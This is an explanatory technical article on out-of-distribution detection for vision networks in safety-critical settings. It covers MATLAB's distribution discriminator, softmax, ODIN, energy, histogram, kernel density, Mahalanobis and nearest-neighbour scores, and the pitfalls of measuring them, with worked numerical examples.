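# Out-of-distribution detection with distribution discriminators in the safety assurance of vision models

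## What a distribution discriminator is and what it is meant to catch

A distribution discriminator is a detector that engineers attach to a trained neural network to check whether each new input resembles the network's training data. It computes a score for the input, compares the score with a threshold, and labels the input in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). The name comes from *networkDistributionDiscriminator*, a function that MathWorks introduced in MATLAB R2023a. Most researchers call this task OOD detection.

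The problem arises in medical imaging, where doctors often photograph a chest X-ray on a screen and send the picture to a colleague for a quick opinion. Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, gave such photographs to a network trained on the original digital files. They measured how well it ranked images with a finding above images without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score over six findings fell from 0.86 on the digital files to 0.77 on the photographs. With images from a second hospital, it fell from 0.75 to 0.67. In one patient with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), heat maps showed that the network relied on the diseased part of the right lung in the digital X-ray but on the right collarbone in a photograph of the same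 X-ray.

The network's output had the same form in both cases because a classifier computes a number for every output on a fixed list, whatever the pixels contain. *Machine learning and machine learned prediction in chest X-ray images* (2025) describes this problem in a hospital that changes its equipment, where the model still gives a prediction but has no way to detect whether the input was OOD. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe networks that assign objects of an unknown class to a known class with high confidence. A discriminator leaves the prediction unchanged and adds a second output that indicates whether the input appears to be OOD.

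### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

MathWorks defines in-distribution (ID) data as the data used to build the model, plus any data "sufficiently similar" to them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are sufficiently different, perhaps because the method, date or conditions of collection changed, or because somebody gathered them for another purpose. Its example is a model trained on clear X-ray images that then receives images from a lower-quality camera.

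The word "sufficiently" is vague, but the mathematical definition is too strict to replace it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as ID when the joint distribution of images X and their correct labels Y is identical in training and testing, P_train(X,Y) = P_test(X,Y), and as OOD when the two distributions differ in any way. Almost every real deployment would count as OOD under this definition, since a new ward or season slightly changes the mix of images. The definition also compares distributions over whole collections of images, so it can't be applied to a single image, which is what a detector has to judge.

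For safety work, it is more useful to define out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs relative to the in-distribution (ID) data on which engineers measured the network's performance. An input is OOD when it differs so much from those data that the measured performance is no longer a reliable guide to the network's output. How large that difference must be depends on the network and the task, so somebody has to choose a score and a threshold.

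### Changes in appearance and changes in content

An input can differ from the training data in its appearance or in its content. Covariate shift is a change in appearance, in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X), the correct label for a given image, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. The paper also lists blurred cameras, loosened sensor mountings, heavier fog than the designers expected, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain.

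Semantic shift is a change in content, usually the appearance of a new kind of object. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a road system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for it. This is a worse problem than darkness, because the correct label is not among the network's possible outputs and a better image would not help. The two shifts can also occur together, as with a bicycle after dark.

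Hodge and colleagues also count what they call concept shift as semantic shift. In concept shift, the images stay the same but the correct labels change. For example, a road authority might decide that electric scooters now count as bicycles. The scooters would look exactly as they did before, so a discriminator could not detect the change using any score computed from the image.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to covariate shift. According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift, because a good network is expected to cope with changes in appearance. This is reasonable, since a driving system that rejected every image taken at dusk would be of little use. But they make an exception for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where the designers may want predictions only on inputs that closely match the training data.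 The smartphone photographs support this exception, since the network did worse on them even though they showed the same lungs with the same diseases. A safety engineer who takes a detector from the literature therefore has to check which kind of shift its designers meant it to detect.

Some changes in appearance are also hard to see. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained networks on chest X-rays from one collection and tested them on images from that collection and three others. They grouped the test images by frequency profile, which is how an image's energy divides between coarse shapes and fine detail. The networks' performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much, and visible or demographic differences did not readily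 explain the gaps. Citing earlier work, they add that detectors based on distances between a network's internal features can miss subtle shifts in how a machine acquires an image.

### Three boundaries

People often speak of a system being "outside its domain" as if there were one line to cross. There are at least three.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. People write it down, usually before they collect any data. The idea began with automated driving, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, has since adapted it to machine learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example ODD for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of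 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, within set limits of sideways offset and tilt. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible in clear daylight.

The training distribution depends on the data the developers collected, which may cover the specified conditions well or badly. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network's output is acceptably correct. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes. Nobody can determine a scope's exact boundary, because that would require knowing the correct output for every possible image.

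A traffic sign example from Hodge and colleagues shows how the operational design domain (ODD), training data coverage and model scope can differ. A car built for the European market may encounter a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images. The sign is inside the ODD, since the car is supposed to handle European roads, but outside the region that the training data cover adequately. Whether it falls within the model scope depends on whether the network happens to read it correctly. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD.

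Training data can also include images from outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues compared a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images with their ODD, 7,868 of them, about 64%, fell inside it, and they removed the rest before training. A discriminator fitted to the full set could have accepted an image from a badly misaligned approach, even though the system was never meant to operate there. They checked the images against the ODD using the aircraft's position and attitude, which in service would come from other sensors. The image alone may not reveal either.

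A discriminator targets the boundary of the training distribution and only loosely approximates the other two boundaries, because a network can fail on a familiar image and succeed on a strange one. Dario and colleagues dispute the label "OOD" for most existing detectors. If a score comes from the network's internal features or its output, a low value may mean that the image was unusual or that the network misread an ordinary one. They would call such a detector a monitor of model scope and reserve "OOD monitor" for checks on the input itself, such as its brightness or edge content. By that standard, no method in the MathWorks function would be an OOD monitor, because all of them compute their scores from the network's layers. The objection is a sound warning that an engineer cannot tell from a low score what went wrong. In common usage, however, "OOD detector" still covers both kinds.

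### From image to response

The detector works as a pipeline of input, score, threshold, label and response. MathWorks' documentation gives a small worked example using a network that recognises handwritten digits. The ID inputs are ordinary digit images. To create the OOD inputs, the example multiplies every pixel value by 0.3 and adds 0.1, which turns black and white into two similar greys. This is pure covariate shift because each image still shows the same digit.

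Each image passes through the network, and the discriminator computes a score, which here is the probability that the network gives to its top class. Other scores draw on other parts of the network, but a higher score always means "more like the training data". The function has already set the threshold at 0.9743. An image that scores above it, such as 0.99, gets the label ID, and an image that scores at or below it, such as 0.97, gets the label OOD. About 96% of the labels are right over the ordinary and greyed digits together. The example chooses the threshold and measures the accuracy on the same images, so this figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

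The discriminator only labels an input as in or out of distribution, and the label has no effect unless the surrounding system responds to it. Yang and colleagues mention a car that warns the driver and hands over control, and a food classifier that rejects a user's selfie. A hospital might send a flagged X-ray to a radiologist without having the model interpret it.

The same structure of score and threshold appears throughout the research literature, for instance in the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and sort out its older neighbours:

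- Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and has no need to tell classes apart.
- Novelty detection looks for new categories, often in order to learn from them later.
- Open-set recognition asks a classifier to name the known classes and reject the unknown ones, which is very nearly OOD detection under another name.
- Outlier detection sifts a dataset that is already complete, with no separate training stage.

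A distribution discriminator is classed as OOD detection because the network it monitors must continue to perform its own task. In machine learning, "discriminator" also has an older meaning, the half of a generative adversarial network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Both kinds of discriminator sort inputs into two groups, but they have little else in common.

### Counting the mistakes

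A detector can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag an ID input, which is a false alarm, or accept an OOD input, which is a miss. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The table below shows ten images with invented scores, for a network trained on clear chest X-rays. The threshold is 0.60.

| Image | Truth | Score | Label | Result |
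|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear chest X-ray | ID | 0.97 | ID | correct |
| Clear chest X-ray | ID | 0.93 | ID | correct |
| Clear chest X-ray | ID | 0.88 | ID | correct |
| Chest X-ray from a noisy old machine | OOD | 0.85 | ID | miss |
| Clear chest X-ray | ID | 0.81 | ID | correct |
| Smartphone photo of a chest X-ray | OOD | 0.66 | ID | miss |
| X-ray of a knee | OOD | 0.58 | OOD | correct |
| Clear chest X-ray, patient slightly turned | ID | 0.52 | OOD | false alarm |
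| Photo of a cat | OOD | 0.35 | OOD | correct |
| Random noise | OOD | 0.12 | OOD | correct |

One of the five ID images is flagged, so the false alarm rate is 20%. Two of the five OOD images are not flagged, so the miss rate is 40%. Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 0.50 would remove the false alarm, but the discriminator would then also miss the knee image.

Two other measures allow comparisons between detectors with different thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. (The figures for the smartphone photographs were also AUROCs, but they compared images with and without disease.) The ID image scores higher in 21 of the table's 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. FPR95 is the miss rate when the threshold is low enough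 to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, that means accepting all five, so the threshold must drop to just below 0.52. Three of the five OOD images then pass, so the FPR95 is 60% even though the AUROC is 0.84.

FPR stands for "false positive rate", but papers disagree on which class is positive, and this can reverse the meaning of a result. MathWorks and Yang and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts. Dario and colleagues treat rejection as positive, so a false positive is an image that the monitor rejects although the network had it right. AUROC is the same under either choice of class, provided that the direction of the score is also reversed, but FPR95 can change. If OOD were the positive class in the table, the detector would have to catch all five OOD images, which takes a threshold of 0.85. It would then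 flag two of the five ID images, giving a false positive rate of 40% instead of 60%. Hodge and colleagues sensibly recommend that a safety requirement give a numerical false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, but such a requirement can be tested only if the positive class is also specified. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" keep their meanings under either convention.

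## Scores computed from the classifier's output

The simplest scores use numbers that a classifier already produces, so engineers can add them to a finished network without retraining it. MathWorks offers three, called "baseline", "odin" and "energy", which all start from the classifier's logits.

### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. A larger logit means stronger support for that class, but logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If f_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

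p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits 5, 2 and 1 for image A. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5, so softmax gives the top class a probability of 148.4/158.5 = 0.936. For image B, the logits are 1, −2 and −3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 0.14 and 0.05, and the top class again gets 0.936. Each of B's logits is 4 lower than A's, which divides every exponential by the same factor. That factor cancels, so the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits and lose their overall level.

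### Maximum softmax probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the probability of the top class, max p_i, as a detection score. This is the "baseline" method in the MathWorks function.

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not suggest treating the top class's probability as a direct measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function. A small increase in one logit can change the probabilities a great deal, so the network rarely spreads its probability evenly over the classes. But a detector only needs ID images to score higher than OOD images. Real digits usually scored higher than the noise, with an AUROC of 0.90.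 Against images of printed characters, the AUROC was 0.85. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC against photographs of scenes was 0.95.

Even when the ranking is good, the scores can be so close together near 1 that a small change in the threshold has a large effect. MathWorks' *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with sensor data from a simulated chemical plant instead of images. The network was trained to recognise normal operation and 17 kinds of fault. When tested on three kinds of fault that were missing from its training data, it classified every case as normal operation. Applying a threshold of 0.9861 to the softmax score accepted 92.5% of the ID test data and 0.07% of the new faults. A lower threshold that accepted 94.6% of the ID data also accepted 30.4% of the new faults.

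### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to the softmax score and called the result ODIN. The first is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j/T)

Ordinary softmax has T = 1, while Liang and colleagues often used T = 1000. At such a high temperature, all the probabilities are nearly equal, but their small differences can still be used to rank the images. This ranking depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, whereas at T = 1 the second-largest logit usually matters far more than the smaller ones.

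In their CIFAR-10 network, a dog image produced a high logit for "dog", a fairly high one for "cat", and much lower ones for "car" and "truck". The "cat" logit lowers the ordinary softmax score even though the image is in-distribution. A high temperature can help because it gives more weight to the large gaps between "dog" and the vehicles. An OOD image in the same test also had one large logit, but its other logits were close together.

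The second change is a small perturbation of the input. ODIN calculates how the top class's probability would respond to a change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises that probability:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇_x log S_top(x; T))

Here ∇_x is the gradient, the rate of change with respect to each pixel. The score is the network's top probability for the altered image x̃ at temperature T. For small ε, the perturbation raises the logarithm of the score by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so the perturbation widens the gap between their scores and those of OOD images.

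The "odin" option in MATLAB appears to include only the temperature scaling. MathWorks describes its scores as "rescaled softmax activations", and the function has no setting for the size of a perturbation. The documentation for the *ODINDistributionDiscriminator* object that the option creates lists only a method, a network, a temperature and a threshold as properties. The results that Liang and colleagues published for the full method may therefore not hold for this option.

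The same documentation applies the option to the ordinary and greyed digits with T = 1000 and gets a threshold of 0.1009. The threshold is this low because, with ten classes and such a high temperature, every top probability is just above 0.1. A score of 0.1009 means that the top logit exceeds the average of the other nine by about 10. The discriminator flags 90.7% of the greyed digits, again measured on the same images used to set the threshold.

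The full method performed much better than the baseline on some published tests. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the FPR95 for patches cropped from another photograph collection from 34.7% to 4.3%. The improvement was much smaller on a near-OOD test, in which Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD data. The FPR95 on that test fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

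These figures also depend on having examples of the OOD data in advance. For each OOD collection, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and chose the T and ε that gave the lowest miss rate on them. They report that the choice of tuning images did not seem to matter. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this procedure gives each OOD collection in the benchmark its own ε, and proposes a way to choose ε without OOD images. This better matches the situation of a safety engineer, who seldom has a sample of the inputs that will cause problems.

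### The energy score

Temperature scaling does not recover the overall level of the logits. Images A and B have the same gaps, so they get the same scaled softmax score at every temperature. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the level:

energy score = T · log Σ_j exp(f_j/T)

In physics-style notation, the energy is the negative of this score, so familiar images should have low energy and a high energy score. At T = 1, image A scores log(158.5) = 5.07 and image B scores log(2.90) = 1.07, which preserves the difference of 4 that softmax discarded.

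The table adds an image C, which has one logit close to its top logit and one far below it, like the dog. The ODIN column uses temperature scaling alone.

| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax | ODIN, T = 1000 | Energy score, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 0.33411 | 5.07 |
| B | 1, −2, −3 | 0.936 | 0.33411 | 1.07 |
| C | 5, 2.3, −3 | 0.937 | 0.33452 | 5.07 |

Only the energy score separates A from B. Only temperature scaling clearly separates A from C, whose average gap is 5.35 instead of 3.5.

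Liu and colleagues explain the weakness of softmax by showing that, at T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. This is 5 − 5.07 for image A and 1 − 1.07 for image B, or −0.07 for both. The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between ID and OOD images. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an OOD picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

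There is less reason to expect high logits overall on familiar images. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the logit of the correct class on the training images, and that the energy score closely follows the largest logit. But the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability, which depends only on the gaps between logits, so images A and B would have the same loss. Because the loss does not require familiar images to have high logits overall, each network must be tested to see whether they do.

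Their tests on a network trained on CIFAR-10 favour energy, though not on every measure:

| OOD images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 30.8% | 8.3% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 52.2% | 27.6% | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 56.0% | 33.7% | 0.898 | 0.926 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 59.5% | 40.1% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
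| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Average | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

The FPR95 improves on all six collections, but the AUROC gets worse for house numbers and textures. The two can disagree because FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, while AUROC covers all of them. Even the better average FPR95 leaves a third of the OOD images undetected. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) still describes energy as the more reliable way to use the logits, and says it was developed because raw softmax and logit scores are overconfident.

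An energy threshold is also meaningful only for the network and temperature for which engineers set it. In one MathWorks example with ten digit classes and T = 10, the threshold is 23.55. Ten logits of exactly zero would already give 10 · log(10) = 23.03, so 23.55 is not a high score here, even though it is higher than the scores in the first table.

### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

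All these scores assume that unfamiliar inputs produce less decisive logits. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the opposite happens in a very common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The proof has four steps:

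1. The response of a ReLU consists of two straight pieces. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.
2. Take almost any input and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The input moves outwards along a straight line. There are only finitely many regions and each is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), so the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
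3. In this last region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights there, one logit almost always pulls ahead of all the others, and the gaps grow without limit.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

For instance, suppose the logits of two classes grow as 0.3α and 0.1α. The leading class has a probability of 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and more than 0.99999999 at α = 100. The softmax score rises even though the input becomes more unusual at each step.

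Hein and colleagues point out that temperature scaling cannot prevent this. Dividing the gaps by 1000 only means that α must be 1000 times larger to reach the same probability. ODIN's perturbation does not help either, since it moves the input towards higher confidence. The proof concerns softmax, but its third step also matters for the energy score, which is never lower than the largest logit. If that logit grows without limit, the energy score does too.

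The theorem does not apply directly to images, because the maximum pixel value limits α. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect in practice by taking random noise and increasing α until the network gave one class a probability of 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images for each of the four datasets still received a top probability above 95%. Valid images can thus produce the same failure, although these came from a deliberate search for high confidence.

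The softmax score can fail even more badly when a search starts from noise and makes limited changes to each pixel. Hein and colleagues' MNIST network gave smoothed random noise an average top probability of only 46%, and the softmax score separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.998. After they adjusted the noise to maximise the top probability, the average rose to 100% and the AUROC fell to 0.031. The adjusted noise scored higher than real digits almost every time, although it still looked nothing like a digit.

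Some classifiers avoid this failure. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. But they concluded that in a ReLU network the problem cannot be removed by any adjustment of the softmax output.

### Random noise in the digits example

Some random noise scores highly without any search. In another example with the digits network, MathWorks generates 1,000 images in which every pixel has a random brightness, then requests a softmax threshold that accepts at most 2.5% of them. The function sets the threshold at 0.9998 so that about 2.5% of the noise scores lie above it. Roughly 25 images of noise therefore received a top probability of more than 99.98%.

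The greyed digits led to a threshold of 0.9743 for the same network and score. A discriminator with that threshold would accept those 25 or so noise images, along with any others that scored between 0.9743 and 0.9998. An engineer who had tested only greyed digits would have no warning of this. Raising the threshold to 0.9998 reduces the misses on noise but may also flag many real digits. The noise example includes no real digits, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate.

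The results on noise also vary between networks. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network gave noise an average top probability of 91%, compared with 46% in the tests by Hein and colleagues, who used a different network and smoother noise. A good result on one network is weak evidence about another, even when both recognise the same digits.

*Diffusion Denoising Process for Perceptron Bias in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a classifier learns the features that separate its classes and may ignore those the classes share. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs may ignore eyes because they do little to distinguish the two, even though eyes would help show whether an image contains an animal at all. This explanation does not depend on extreme inputs, but the paper presents it as an assumption. If it is right, no formula applied to the logits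 can restore information that earlier layers have discarded.

### Networks without a single softmax output

In the MathWorks function, the "baseline", "odin" and "energy" methods work only for networks that have one output and end in a softmax layer. This excludes regression networks, which estimate a quantity such as an angle or a distance and have no class probabilities, and most object detectors, which usually have several outputs. Both are common in driving and aviation, where a system often has to work out where something is as well as what it is. For these networks, the function offers only density scores, which it computes from the network's internal layers.

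## Scores computed from the network's internal features

Each layer of a network turns an image into a set of numbers called activations. Researchers also call them features, because some respond to recognisable things such as edges, textures or wheels. To compute a score, engineers usually collect the features of many ID images once, then measure how well the features of each new image fit them.

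### The histogram-based score

The "hbos" method in MathWorks' function takes its name from the histogram-based outlier score. It gives a low score to an image whose feature values were rare among the ID images. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the ID images through the network and record the activations of one or more chosen layers, as one long row of numbers per image.
2. Find the principal components of these rows. A principal component is a weighted sum of activations. The first is the sum that varies most across the ID images, and each later one varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with those before it.
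3. Divide each component's variance by the largest variance, and drop every component that does not exceed a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.001, a component stays only if it varies more than a thousandth as much as the first.
4. Build a histogram of each remaining component's values over the ID images. The function makes the bins narrow where values are common and wide where they are rare, then scales the heights so that the tallest bin has height 1.
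5. For a new image, compute the same components, look up the height h_k of the bin that each value falls into, and add the logarithms:

score = Σ_k log h_k

If the function uses several layers, the sum covers all their components. Suppose an image's three components fall into bins of height 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −1.61, so the score is −2.41. No score can exceed 0, and each extra component tends to lower it, so a threshold of −54 for one network can't be compared with a threshold of −43 for another.

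If a value lies outside its histogram's range, the height is 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, which makes the whole score minus infinity however ordinary the other values are, so the detector rejects the image at any finite threshold.

This rule can cause false alarms on new ID images. Testing it on the original ID images cannot reveal them, because those images define the ranges and so always fall inside. With n ID images, the chance that a new one falls below the smallest or above the largest recorded value of a given component is 2/(n + 1), or about 1.1% for 177 images. The chance that at least one value falls outside its range grows with the number of components, reaching about 20% for 20 independent components. Using more ID images reduces the problem.

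*Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier, more lenient score, which records the range of every neuron on the training set and counts how many neurons fall outside their range on a new image. One stray value then lowers the score only slightly.

### The independence assumption

Adding the logarithms of the heights is equivalent to multiplying the heights. Multiplying the probabilities of several values gives the probability of seeing them together only if the values are statistically independent, meaning knowing one gives no information about the others. Principal components are uncorrelated, but this rules out only straight-line relationships between them.

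Suppose the first component takes every value between −2 and 2 equally often, and the second is either half the first or minus half the first, with equal probability. The two are uncorrelated, and on a plot the ID images form a flattened X. An input with the values 1.8 and 0 lies between two arms of the X, where no ID image falls. But both histograms are flat, so each value is as common as any other on its own, and the input gets the maximum score of 0.

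Dependence between components can also exaggerate a small oddity, because a single unusual detail lowers the score twice if two components carry the same information. MathWorks warns that dependent features can give poor results and that using several layers can add more of them.

### The kernel density score

A histogram changes height abruptly at the edges of its bins. Suppose a bin of height 0.6 ends at 1.5 and the next has height 0.2. A value of 1.49999 adds −0.51 to the score, while 1.50001 adds −1.61. A difference of 0.00002 in the value therefore changes the score by 1.10, which may be enough to change the label.

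Such differences can arise when engineers develop a discriminator in MATLAB and then generate C, C++ or CUDA code for the final device. Rounding errors accumulate differently in the generated code and can push a value across a bin edge. The device may then reject an image that the same discriminator accepted during development, which undermines any earlier test results.

MATLAB R2026a added a "kde" method, which uses kernel density estimation to replace the histogram's steps with a continuous curve. It places a small smooth bump at each in-distribution value and adds the bumps together. To save computation, the function keeps only enough points to preserve the shape of the curve and draws straight lines between them. A tiny change in a feature therefore causes only a small change in the score, which can flip a label only if the score was already very close to the threshold. MathWorks recommends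 this method for deployment, although it takes longer to set up. Like the histogram score, the kernel score adds up the components separately and so assumes they are independent.

### A vehicle detector as an example

The YOLO v4 network finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. MathWorks' *Out-of-Distribution Data Discriminator for YOLO v4 Object Detector* adapts a small version of it to find vehicles. The example trains on 177 (60%) of the dataset's 295 images, each of which has one or two labelled vehicles. Because the network has two outputs and no single softmax layer, the example uses the histogram score, which it computes from the first output layer.

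The example uses the same 177 images as the ID data, and the function sets the threshold at −42.65 so that at least 95% of them score above it. The example creates OOD data by flipping every training image left to right, turning it upside down, or inverting its colours. The table gives the results for all the images and for one sample image.

| Images | AUROC | Accepted as ID | Score of the sample image | Did the network find the car in the sample? |
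|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 95% | −23.6 | Yes |
| Flipped left to right | 0.74 | 61% | −37.4 | Yes |
| Upside down | 0.96 | 16% | −∞ | No |
| Colours inverted | 0.89 | 35% | −∞ | No |

Counting the 61% as misses would be too strict. A mirrored car still looks like a car, and the network found it in the sample, so many of the flipped images may be ID. The upside-down and inverted images are more concerning because the network failed on both versions of the sample. The discriminator rejected both, but it accepted 35% of the inverted images overall. The example does not include how often the network found the vehicles in those images, so how much harm accepting them would do is unknown.

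The function set the threshold to produce the acceptance rate for the original images, so that rate is not evidence of a low false alarm rate. The same images were also used to train the network and define the histograms. The other 118 images would have given a fairer test, and some of them might have scored minus infinity. The OOD images are also weak evidence, because each is an altered copy of a training image, with the same vehicle and background, whereas a detector on the road would have to deal with snow, a dirty lens or a kind of vehicle missing from the training data.

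The example also checks the independence assumption using the rank correlation between each pair of components, none of which differs significantly from zero. But rank correlation measures only whether one value tends to rise or fall with another, so it would also be zero for the X-shaped data above.

### Distances to classes and to neighbours

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, defined it as

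M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of features, usually from the last layer before the logits, and μ_c is their average over the training images of class c. The covariance matrix Σ measures how the features vary, individually and together, around their class averages. The score is the negative of a squared distance, so it is 0 at a class centre and falls in every direction from there.

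Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes the distance relative to the features' usual spread. If two uncorrelated features have within-class variances of 4 and 0.25, moving 2 units from the centre along the first gives a score of −2²/4 = −1, and moving 2 units along the second gives −2²/0.25 = −16. The histogram method's cutoff, by contrast, can entirely remove a component that had low variance in training, and a large change along that component would then have no effect on the score.

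The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that these distributions all have the same shape and orientation. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such distributions lead to a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are distributed differently. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on a classifier's features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the features of each class did not match a Gaussian.

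Sun and colleagues proposed a score that assumes no particular shape. They divide each feature list by its length, so that only its direction matters, and store the results for all training images. For a new image with features z*, they sort the stored lists by distance and use the k-th nearest, z_(k):

score = −‖z* − z_(k)‖

The k-nearest-neighbor score used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. It still assumes that OOD images lie far from ID images in feature space. It also requires the system to store and search the training features, though modern software can search them in milliseconds.

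For the same CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues report these FPR95 values:

| OOD images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.7% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 45.2% | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 54.6% | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 66.5% | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 62.5% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |

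The nearest-neighbour score has the best average, but the Mahalanobis score does better on three of the five collections. The Mahalanobis score misses 6% of one collection of scenes but more than 83% of another, so knowing that images show unfamiliar scenes is not enough to predict which score will work.

The full method of Lee and colleagues also adds scores from several layers and alters the input slightly, as ODIN does. These additions accounted for much of its success. On a CIFAR-10 network tested with images of house numbers, the distance alone missed 45.5% of the OOD images at a 95% acceptance rate, compared with 13.5% for ODIN. With both additions, the miss rate fell to 3.6%. Mahalanobis++ makes a simpler change, applying the length normalisation of the nearest-neighbour score to the Mahalanobis score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and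 Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes this variant among its methods.

### Features that the network has discarded

Distances and histograms cannot detect a difference that is missing from the features. The previous section mentioned the assumption that a classifier may ignore features that do not help to separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* by training a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, since the network had not been trained to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

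To estimate how much information is missing, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ID and OOD images. No real detector has this advantage, because its designers don't know which OOD inputs will arrive. The oracle still could not fully separate the two groups on difficult collections, which shows that the information is at least hard to extract. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot.

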